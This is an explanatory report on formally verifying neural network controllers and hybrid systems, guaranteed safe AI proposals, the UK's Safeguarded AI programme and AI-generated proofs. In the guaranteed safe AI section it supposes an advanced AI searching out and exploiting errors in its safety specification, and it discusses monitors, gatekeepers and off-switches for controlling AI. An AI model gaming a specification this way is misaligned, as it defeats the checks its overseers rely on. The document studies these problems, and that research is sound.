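Research incentives help explain the state of the tools. Two thirds of the experts agreed that academics put too little effort into making software usable and robust, and 61% agreed that academics care too much about novelty. In the comments, experts repeatedly wrote that researchers get publications and promotions for new ideas, not for maintaining a program, and that there is little funding for maintenance. They disagreed about who should do this work. While 38.5% wanted academia to develop usable tools because the market is too small for most companies, 36.2% wanted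 academia to stop at prototypes and leave the rest to industry.

Poor tools can drive away people who have already tried formal methods. In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, tool deficiencies were the most important obstacle for respondents who planned to use formal methods less. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) also reports that documentation was incomplete and that terminology differed so much between tools that their results were hard to compare.

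Althoff and colleagues report that the linear systems category of ARCH-COMP, a competition for hybrid systems verification tools, once had nine entrants but by 2025 had only two, CORA and JuliaReach. The lack of reward for maintaining tools may explain the decline, but it could also be a sign of maturity. CORA and JuliaReach include many of the methods that earlier tools introduced, so there is less reason to build another tool. Researchers may also have moved on to harder problems, since the nonlinear and falsification categories still attract more tools.

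These explanations could all be true, but JuliaReach's trouble with changes to its programming language suggests that maintenance is at least part of the problem. Depending on a tool maintained by a few researchers would be a considerable risk for an aircraft maker that needs to repeat its proofs for as long as an aircraft is in service, which is often several decades.

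## What changed when neural networks became controllers?

In a runtime assurance design, the advanced controller that nobody has proved safe is now often a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A training program sets the weights and constants, called the network's parameters, by adjusting them until the network does well on examples or in simulation.

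In one respect a trained network is easier to verify than Toyota's engine controller. Its parameters define an exact mathematical function, so nobody has to work out what a diagram means. But the network contains no readable rule that a person could base a proof on, such as the car's condition for accelerating.

### The network in the loop

A neural network controller works in steps. At the start of each step, it reads the state of the plant (the physical process) and computes a control input. The input stays constant until the next step, while the plant's state changes according to its differential equations.

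The obvious way to analyse this loop is to alternate two calculations. One tool bounds the network's possible outputs for the current set of states, and another computes a flowpipe for the plant under any input within those bounds. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that this method is easy to build from existing tools and easy to prove sound. But it does not track which input belongs to which state, and the resulting error can be enormous.

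Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and a network sets its sideways speed u every half-second. The network has learned to steer back to the centre by setting u = −x. After one step the car is at x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so each step halves the distance. A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within a millimetre of it after ten steps.

If a tool treats the two ranges separately, it uses only the fact that x and u are each between −1 and 1. It then has to allow for a car that is 1 metre to the right and steering further right, even though the network would never steer right from there. The computed range therefore extends to 1.5 metres after one step and to about 58 metres after ten.

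More accurate methods keep the connection between the network's output and the state by describing the output as a function of the state. If a real network approximates −x with an error of up to 0.1, the tool can write the output as u = −x + e, where e is between −0.1 and 0.1. The next position is then 0.5x + 0.5e, so the range shrinks to 0.55 metres after one step and eventually to 0.1. CROWN-Reach, a tool from the University of Illinois, combines such linear bounds with Taylor models of the plant. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that these methods often give tighter flowpipes but take much more computation, because they carry polynomials in many variables from step to step.

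### Two ways to verify a small network

All of these methods need bounds on the network itself. Take a network with one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 3, and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.2. One way to prove it is to consider whether each unit is on (its input is positive) or off:

- If both are off, x is at most 0 and y = 0.
- If only the first is on, x is between 0 and 1 and y = x, which is at most 1.
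- If both are on, x is at least 1 and y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is again at most 1.
- The second cannot be on while the first is off, because x would have to be both above 1 and below 0.

So y is never more than 1. The network is linear within each case, so each case is easy to check, but n units can produce 2ⁿ cases, and 300 units can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying such properties is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this growth on every network.

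The other way, bound propagation, carries ranges through the network without splitting into cases. The crudest version uses plain intervals. The first unit's output is between 0 and 3 and the second's is between 0 and 2, so y is at most 3, which is too loose to prove the specification. Linear bounds do better. On this range, ReLU(x) is never above the line 0.75(x + 1), and ReLU(x − 1) is never below α(x − 1) for any slope α between 0 and 1. Therefore

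y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − 2α(x − 1)

With α = 0.375, the x terms cancel and the bound is 1.5. No other slope gives a better bound, so this narrowly fails too.

Modern tools combine the two ideas in a procedure called branch and bound. They split one unit, propagate bounds in each half, and split again only where the bounds are still too loose. In this example, splitting the first unit is enough. If it is off, y is at most 0. If it is on, the first term is exactly x, and α = 0.5 gives y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves the specification with two cases instead of four, and in a large network the procedure can avoid vastly more cases.

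Other tools propagate zonotopes instead of linear bounds through the layers. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) describes an early example, the AI² analyser, which Gehr and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image-processing networks.

### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its table of scores takes up a lot of memory, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each network has 300 ReLU units in 6 layers. It takes five numbers that describe the encounter and outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice, such as turning left.

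In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends a standard algorithm for linear inequalities to handle ReLU units, splitting them into cases only when necessary. They used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires that a network not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that the original checks took from seconds to days and some never finished.

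The 2026 competition included 186 checks of this kind, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of the proofs. It runs on a graphics processor, so faster hardware explains part of this progress, but better bounds and ways of choosing splits also contributed.

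Across the competition's 24 main benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. The table shows its results on six of them.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
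| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the winning verifier proved all the VGGNet-16 properties in the benchmark. Some of those properties let only a single pixel change, so most units stay on or stay off and need no splitting. The transformers contain functions more complicated than ReLU, and the people who proposed that benchmark had removed the easy problems. Another benchmark rewrites networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify because more units could be either on or off.

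The 94% therefore applies to a set of problems that researchers chose to be neither trivial nor hopeless. It also depends on the tools' answers being correct. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool. Hardly any of those problems has a known counterexample, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether the proofs are sound. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

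### Results for whole control loops

Proving a property of the network alone does not show that the machine is safe. An ACAS Xu network could satisfy all ten properties and still give a sequence of advice that leads to a collision. The ARCH-COMP competition has a category for complete loops. In the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report that four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, some with several versions. They describe the networks as fairly simple, with at most 1,000 units and five hidden layers (those between the input and the output). The plants have up to 12 variables.

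CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved 14 versions safe and found violations in 7. CORA left 2 undecided and CROWN-Reach left 1. JuliaReach proved 11 safe, found violations in 4 and left 2 undecided. The fourth tool, immrax, reported on only 6. The table shows how many seconds the first three tools took for some of the proofs, with a dash where a tool produced no proof.

| Problem | Plant variables | Hidden units | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
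|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 100 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Simple car driving to a target | 4 | 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 128 | 412 | 135 | – |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 128 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadcopter reaching a set height | 12 | 192 | 33 | 3,466 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | – | – | – |

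How hard the quadcopter was to verify depended heavily on the size of its starting set. CROWN-Reach had to divide the set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking the range of each uncertain variable to a hundredth of its original width.

Frequent control steps also make a proof harder, because each step adds some error. In a benchmark where a cart balances a pole, the network acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. Only CORA proved anything about this benchmark, and only for ranges 40% as wide as the originals. The docking problem remains unsolved, although its plant is linear and has only four variables. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, which sets a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

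The result for the obstacle-avoiding robot is the most encouraging. Both versions have the same plant and the same number of units, but CORA verified the network trained on whole sets of states about 180 times as fast as the one trained on single points. Engineers can therefore make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it, even though they can't change the physics of the system it controls.

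Two of the benchmarks show that a correct analysis can still mislead. One is VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system similar to ACAS X. An aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending, and the networks must keep the two at least 100 feet apart vertically. The tools found violations when the initial descent rate was 25.5 feet per second or more. The violations come from the starting conditions, since the benchmark's own equations show that no network could have passed from every starting height. From 129 feet, an aircraft that pulls up immediately with the greatest acceleration the rules allow is only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds.

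The other is a pendulum whose network acts every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it meets its specification. immrax cannot represent separate control steps, so its developers assumed that the network reacts continuously, and in that model the pendulum violates the specification. Assuming instant reactions made the result too pessimistic here, though it made the thermostat proof too optimistic.

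This category has changed little in a year. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 12 benchmarks with five tools. The tools that returned in 2026 proved and refuted essentially the same benchmark versions as before, but JuliaReach had become much faster, taking 14 minutes instead of 40 on its proof for a double pendulum.

### When the input is a camera image

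All of these controllers read physical quantities such as speed and distance, so it is possible to state what the network should do. But many of the machines that most need neural networks, such as self-driving cars, have to interpret camera images.

An emergency braking system might have the requirement "if the image shows a pedestrian ahead, brake". A verifier needs a precise description of the images to which this applies. An image is a list of brightness values, and nobody can write a formula that picks out the lists showing a pedestrian in every kind of clothing, posture, weather and light. Engineers use neural networks for this task because they do not know such a formula.

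Researchers mostly verify a substitute called local robustness. They take one image that the network classifies correctly and prove that the answer stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a small amount. In the vision transformer benchmark, that amount is 1/255 of the full brightness range. The proof covers a huge number of images, but a person couldn't tell them apart. If a pedestrian in the original image takes one step to the left, the new image is far outside the proved set.

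Some benchmarks use more meaningful changes. MetaRoom covers small movements of a robot's camera. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. On the traffic sign benchmark, which allows changes of up to 15 brightness levels out of 255, no tool proved any property.

Another approach is to write a specification for the whole car, requiring that it not hit anyone, which avoids having to define what a pedestrian looks like. But a proof about the whole car needs a model of what the camera would record in every situation, so the difficulty moves from the specification to the model. Chen and Sankaranarayanan say that linking the system's state to its possible camera and laser-scanner readings is a hard modelling challenge, but they point to promising work by Shoukry and colleagues for cases where the surroundings are known in advance.

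A neural network can also serve as the model of the camera. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. One network processes the pictures, and a second generates them from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers for other variations in the scene. Joining the two produces a single network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The competition's winner settled all 60 problems in this benchmark. The proofs apply to every picture the generator can produce, but a real camera might record something else, such as a puddle or a parked truck.

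### Language models: too large, and without a specification

Frontier language models are far larger than anything in these competitions. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues write in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that such models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. That is over a thousand times as many as VGGNet-16 has, and over a million times as many as the docking controller, whose layer sizes imply about 68,000.

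Researchers have begun to verify parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on individual attention layers, which determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier word. Its largest detailed test covers the first two of 12 layers in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, for small neighbourhoods around five sample inputs. The proofs constrain how these layers distribute attention, but not what the model writes.

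Text also makes the set of inputs harder to handle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens. A verifier that examines the model's internals does not have to try them all, just as bound propagation does not test images one by one. But it still needs a compact description of the inputs it must cover, which a phrase like "all polite requests for medical advice" does not provide.

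The sentence classifier in VNN-COMP shows how researchers get around this, and what they give up. It decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated variations of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning tool settled all 1,080 cases, and in 662 of them the classifier was wrong somewhere in the box. Even where the classifier is right throughout the box, a new phrasing could land outside it, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

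So size and the lack of a specification are separate obstacles. A verifier fast enough for the largest language model would still need a mathematical statement of what the model must never write. Dolcetti and colleagues note that properties are harder to define for models that generate content than for those that classify it. Whether a response violates "Do not help anyone build a weapon" depends on what the reader knows and intends, and no current notation can express that.

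Conversely, if a language model controlled the thermostat's heater, the specification would still be that the temperature stays between 18 and 22 degrees. The model would be far too large to verify, but a runtime assurance monitor would not need to analyse it.

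## What do proposals for guaranteed safe AI require, and what has been tried?

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI extend this idea from heaters to AI systems. If something outside an AI system could prove that the system's effects are safe, nobody would have to understand its inside. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals and gave it a common definition. Alessandro Abate and Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the paper, know the difficulties of verification at first hand. Abate also co-wrote the account of the ARCH-COMP competition, and Barrett helped to develop Reluplex.

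### Three components

A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces the guarantee that the AI system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Ideally this is a proof that other people can check.

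Hybrid-system verification has the same three parts. If an AI system controlled the thermostat, the world model would consist of the two temperature equations and the switching delay. The specification would be the range from 18 to 22 degrees, and the verifier could be a reachability tool. Under the definition, the world model should also over-approximate all relevant effects where feasible, for the same reason that flowpipes do.

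Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The last column of the table shows where typical work on hybrid systems falls on their scales.

| Component | Lowest level | Highest level | Hybrid systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world | About 3: a model that human experts have fully audited |
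| Specification | 0: none | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts | 3: handwritten formulas for limited properties |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |

A world model at level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, like the network that generated taxiway pictures in the VNN-COMP benchmark. At level 4, somebody has proved that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, meaning it allows everything the real system could do. Dalrymple and colleagues place the models that engineers build by hand for aircraft and cars at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since Toyota's engineers built Model 3 by hand and it makes no allowance for an 11% error in the airflow.

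Many AI systems would also need a world model that includes people, whose behaviour nobody can describe with accurate equations. The paper suggests specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to cover all of them. Cleaveland and colleagues treated the pilot of the other aircraft this way in their ACAS X proof. The method is sound if the set is large enough, but a larger set makes it harder to prove anything.

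Specifications become harder to write as the AI's task becomes more general. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Their DNA synthesis examples also show how the specification and the world model depend on each other. A machine that provably refuses to make certain known pathogens needs little more than a list, but one that must reject any sequence that could contribute to a pathogen or toxin needs a model of how molecular structure causes disease.

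Errors in a specification also matter more for an advanced AI than for a thermostat, because the AI can search for ways to exploit them. Engineers can often specify a measurable substitute for what they care about, but an AI that optimises hard for the substitute may find ways to satisfy it without achieving what they wanted. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification for a system with strong planning abilities may need to be highly accurate. They also require that the AI be able to satisfy it completely, so that further optimisation gains nothing.

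The verifier's scale includes most of the methods engineers already use. Level 4 is an automated search for inputs that make the system fail, which is roughly what falsification tools such as S-TaLiRo do. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered. But their definition also includes guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation, which are little help to someone deciding today whether to deploy a system.

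### From a proof to a probability

A proof relative to a world model can establish that the probability of failure is zero in the model, or below some bound, as Prajna's certificates for random disturbances do. The real world may still differ from the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, then it meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least

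(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in a million and each step takes a second. The guarantee is then 99.94% for ten minutes, about 92% for a day and only about 7% for a month. The real system may do much better, since an error in the model does not always lead to harm. But even when the proof is perfect, a small uncertainty about the model can quickly weaken the guarantee. Somebody also has to estimate ε from evidence about the world, because the proof does not provide it.

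The paper suggests deploying an AI system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Shorter periods are easier to verify, but renewing the guarantee every ten minutes would not reduce the risk over a whole day unless somebody also checked between renewals whether the model still matched reality.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that look for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disable the AI if they find any. Switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous, so a trustworthy backup has to take over and bring the car to a safe state. Hybrid-system researchers had already developed both parts, in Mitsch and Platzer's monitors and the Simplex architecture.

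### The AI, its actions or its products

"Provably safe AI" can mean a proof about the AI itself, about each of its actions, or about something it has made. These proofs differ greatly in difficulty. To see this in the thermostat example, suppose a language model controls the heater and the relay has no delay.

A proof about the AI itself would have to show that the language model never makes a choice that takes the room's temperature outside 18 to 22 degrees. The verifier would have to analyse the model's neural network, and language models are far too large for that.

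Proving that an action is safe requires only the room's equations. If the language model decides every half-minute whether the heater should be on, a checker can calculate the result of each choice beforehand. Heating is safe at 20.56 degrees or below, because the room cannot pass 22 degrees within half a minute. Leaving the heater off is safe at 18.92 degrees or above. Between these temperatures the checker allows either choice, and outside them it allows only the safe one. At least one choice is always safe, so the room stays within its limits whatever the language model chooses.

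A proof could be about a product of the language model, such as an ordinary thermostat program that it writes. Every half-minute, the program turns the heater on if the room is at 19 degrees or below and off if it is at 20.5 or above. A single proof covers all future runs of the program in that room, and the language model has no further part in controlling the room's temperature.

Proofs about an AI's actions have to be produced as fast as the AI acts, and the world model must cover everything that an action could affect. Proofs about an AI's products can take weeks, and people have time to examine the specification, but these proofs suit only tasks that the AI can finish in advance. For example, an AI can write a firewall and hand it over, but a household robot has to keep acting in situations that nobody listed beforehand.

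The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues can accommodate all three. Its central idea is that the verifier must approve an AI's output before it affects the world, so it does not matter how developers trained the AI or whether anyone can interpret it. Their practical examples start with translating programs between languages, which requires a proof about a product. They extend to household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate, for which nobody has a good enough world model or specification.

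### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already argued that proof is the only way people can be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual tasks. They reason that even a far more intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation, so people could rely on a proof from an AI they do not trust.

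They do not expect to prove neural networks safe, because the inner workings of language models appear to them "far too messy" for easy formal verification. Instead, neural networks would discover algorithms and knowledge, which AI would then turn into proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Proof-carrying code is an ordinary program that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The computer checks the proof before running the program.

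Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this check to hardware. Their "provable contract" is secure hardware that tests whether an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. In their example, a terrorist group uses an AGI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only if given a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage.

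These proofs need very different amounts of physics. A chip that runs only approved programs has to check a proof or a cryptographic signature, which is a problem about software and electronics. Design software that releases only molecules "provably safe for humans" would need a model of the human body. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with well-specified problems, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which they consider quite easy to specify. DARPA's HACMS programme had proved a similar property for its quadcopter.

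Their claim that there is no other path goes much further than saying this work is worth doing. They argue that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find a weakness and exploit it. Both later joined Dalrymple in writing the more cautious 2024 paper, which says that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees and recommends a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability research. It also argues that partial successes, such as verified sensors and remote off-switches, would be valuable even if the more ambitious proposals turn out to be infeasible.

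### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's first author, designed it and became its first director. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

The original plan had three parts. Mathematicians and computer scientists would develop languages for world models, specifications and proofs, with software to support them. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning needed to use these tools. Other teams would apply the results in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

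The plan also had a political aim. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann recalls that the demonstrations were meant to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". People would get its benefits through a system that supplies guarantees instead of a general-purpose chat interface. According to the 2024 paper, proofs might help countries agree on this because each party can check a proof without trusting the others, much as nuclear treaties depend on each side being able to verify what the other is doing.

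Much of the mathematics in these proposals continues the work on hybrid systems. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a proof certificate as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. A barrier certificate fits this description. One active project, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, develops supermartingale certificates, the kind Prajna used for systems with random disturbances.

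In April 2025 the University of Oxford announced that nine teams across the UK would work on the first phase of applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). ARIA planned a second call for cyber-physical applications after that.

### Two cancellations

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand, shortly before applications for its main phase were due to close. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the strand was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Dalrymple told colleagues that the programme would probably not select any applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not simply stop. ARIA moved the money to the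 mathematical tools.

In early 2026, ARIA also dropped the planned second call for cyber-physical applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper reduces risk much less if people can get an equally powerful AI without one. Around the same time, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

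Ammann says the programme's overall direction changed because AI had advanced faster than expected in the original thesis and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient to AI, beginning with cybersecurity.

Neither reason was that verification had failed, and Ammann does not suggest that the cyber-physical projects had run into insoluble technical problems. The decisions are therefore weak evidence that the programme failed because of the old obstacles, and no evidence that it had overcome them, since ARIA stopped the planned second phase before it could show whether the methods work on, say, an energy grid.

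ARIA quotes Dalrymple as saying that feedback loops in information technology are "much faster". This is a practical advantage of software if AI will change society sooner than expected, because the programme then has to make a difference sooner. Hackers can attack a new firewall the week it is finished, while the operator of a power grid would probably want much longer to try out a new controller.

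### What the first phase produced

ARIA let the nine first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. Its programme page describes the results of SAILS, a project on the supply of medicines. The project's leaders, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. They built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for AI with safety guarantees. They are now working with industrial partners to build and test such systems.

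This is useful preparation, since any verification project starts with writing the model and the specification. But ARIA's published account does not mention a proof about a working controller, and a supply chain has little of the fast continuous motion that makes cars and aircraft so hard to verify. The account therefore adds little evidence about verifying hybrid systems.

### Cybersecurity first

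Ammann keeps cyber-physical control as a later goal. Possible applications include car electronics, medical devices, industrial processes, and the flight of aircraft and spacecraft. Some of these systems would have a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof about how the three behave together. The thesis includes hybrid automata among the models the new tools should support, and barrier functions among the certificates.

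The order of work follows the record of formal methods in industry, where proofs about software have been far more common than proofs about physical behaviour. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May, argues that code attacked only through a network or other data connection has a limited range of possible behaviours. In principle, engineers can describe that range completely and prove that the code stays within the intended part of it. They need a model of the computer and the attacker, but not of the weather or the human body.

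With the restriction to code, ARIA excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people, on badly configured systems, on compromised suppliers or on physical signals that leak from a chip. It estimates that purely digital attacks account for only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide.

Dalrymple's idea of what to demonstrate also changed. Dalrymple originally wanted to show that AI could run parts of infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and air traffic control with a guarantee. In the November interview, the leading candidate was a formally verified firewall for connections that such infrastructure once made over dedicated wires and now makes over the open internet. ARIA presents this as a way to protect the public from AI risks, because AI makes sophisticated attacks available to more people. The firewall would protect infrastructure from other people's AI whether or not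 governments ever agreed on a gatekeeper.

The programme has thus moved towards proofs about products. AI agents would write software and proofs, and a small trusted program would check the proofs, so in principle nobody has to trust the agents. But Ammann lists two open questions: how far the benefits still depend on AI systems being reliable and aligned with their users' intentions, and whether it is safe to assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". People still have to examine the specifications and assumptions, which AI will also help write.

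### Funding since July 2026

In its May call, ARIA offered £20 million. It planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams", with about £2.5 to £3.5 million each, to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Suggested targets included the network defences of critical infrastructure, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers. A Red Team would try to break everything the Blue Teams built.

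The work runs in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the Red Team attacks it for one week, and the Blue Team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target. The attacks are necessary because, as ARIA notes, the specification may be incomplete, and real attackers may use a route that the threat model leaves out. A successful attack on a verified component would probably reveal a mistake in the specification or threat model rather than in the proof.

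Applications closed on 1 July, and ARIA intended the first projects to start on 1 September. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists that call as archived and says the successful teams will be announced "in the coming months". Blue Teams can still apply through a rolling call, which closes on 31 October 2026 according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way. All projects under the May call must finish by the end of November 2027. Ammann leaves open whether the programme will hold another call in other fields before then.

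## Can AI that writes proofs remove the old obstacles?

Safeguarded AI plans to have AI agents write its proofs, because human experts are scarce and slow. The best-known measure of the expert labor a proof requires comes from seL4, the operating-system core that protected DARPA's helicopter. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, for a program of 8,700 lines of C. Each expert therefore verified about eight lines of the program per week.

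AI has since made proofs much easier to find, but finding the proof is only one of the five jobs in proving a machine safe. People also have to write the model, write the specification, check the proof, and keep it valid as the machine changes. Better search helps with some of these jobs much more than others.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Programmers often look for faults in a software library with a fuzz test, a program that feeds the library huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Like simulation, fuzzing covers only the inputs tried. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem that turned fuzz tests into proofs.

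EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved properties of 239 test programs from 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Each proof shows that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

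The proofs are long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof for the proof checker Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

The guarantees have clear limits:

- They cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory.
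- They apply only to the parts of each library that the test program uses.
- They rule out crashes, but not wrong answers. A library that decodes images could return the wrong picture every time and still meet the specification.

The 123 libraries are also the successes. Anthropic published specifications for other programs that Claude could not prove.

The specifications were easy to write because the existing fuzz tests already defined what counted as a failure. seL4's proof is much stronger because it shows that the code does exactly what a detailed specification requires, so the two projects' costs are not directly comparable. Relying on the new proofs also means trusting the models of the processor and of Linux. Rocq can check that a proof follows from those models, but not that the models match a real computer. Anthropic therefore released some of the trusted components and invited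 outsiders to check the work.

Other projects offer similar evidence. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. That project combines AI with expert guidance. *Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) describes AI agents working on a trading platform's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers' records consistent. In 17 hours, the agents proved 26 claims that the company's engineers had assumed. Falda estimates that this was about 60 times as fast per claim as the team's earlier method.

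Examples from mathematics suggest that AI now needs little human help to find proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude could complete a surprising number of proof steps but still needed a person to guide it as a "project manager". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a later project in which Claude agents produced a machine-checked proof in eleven days. Mathematicians had been working on a multi-year effort to formalise the theorem since 2024. People sometimes commented on the agents' priorities, but Anthropic reports that the only formal text they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, which is far shorter than a safety requirement for a car would be.

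### Finding proofs about physical systems

*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also find proofs about physical systems. It connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X, the theorem prover behind the ACAS X and train proofs. GPT-5 analyses the problem and writes a proof script. KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it fails. GPT-5 then summarises what it has learned and tries again.

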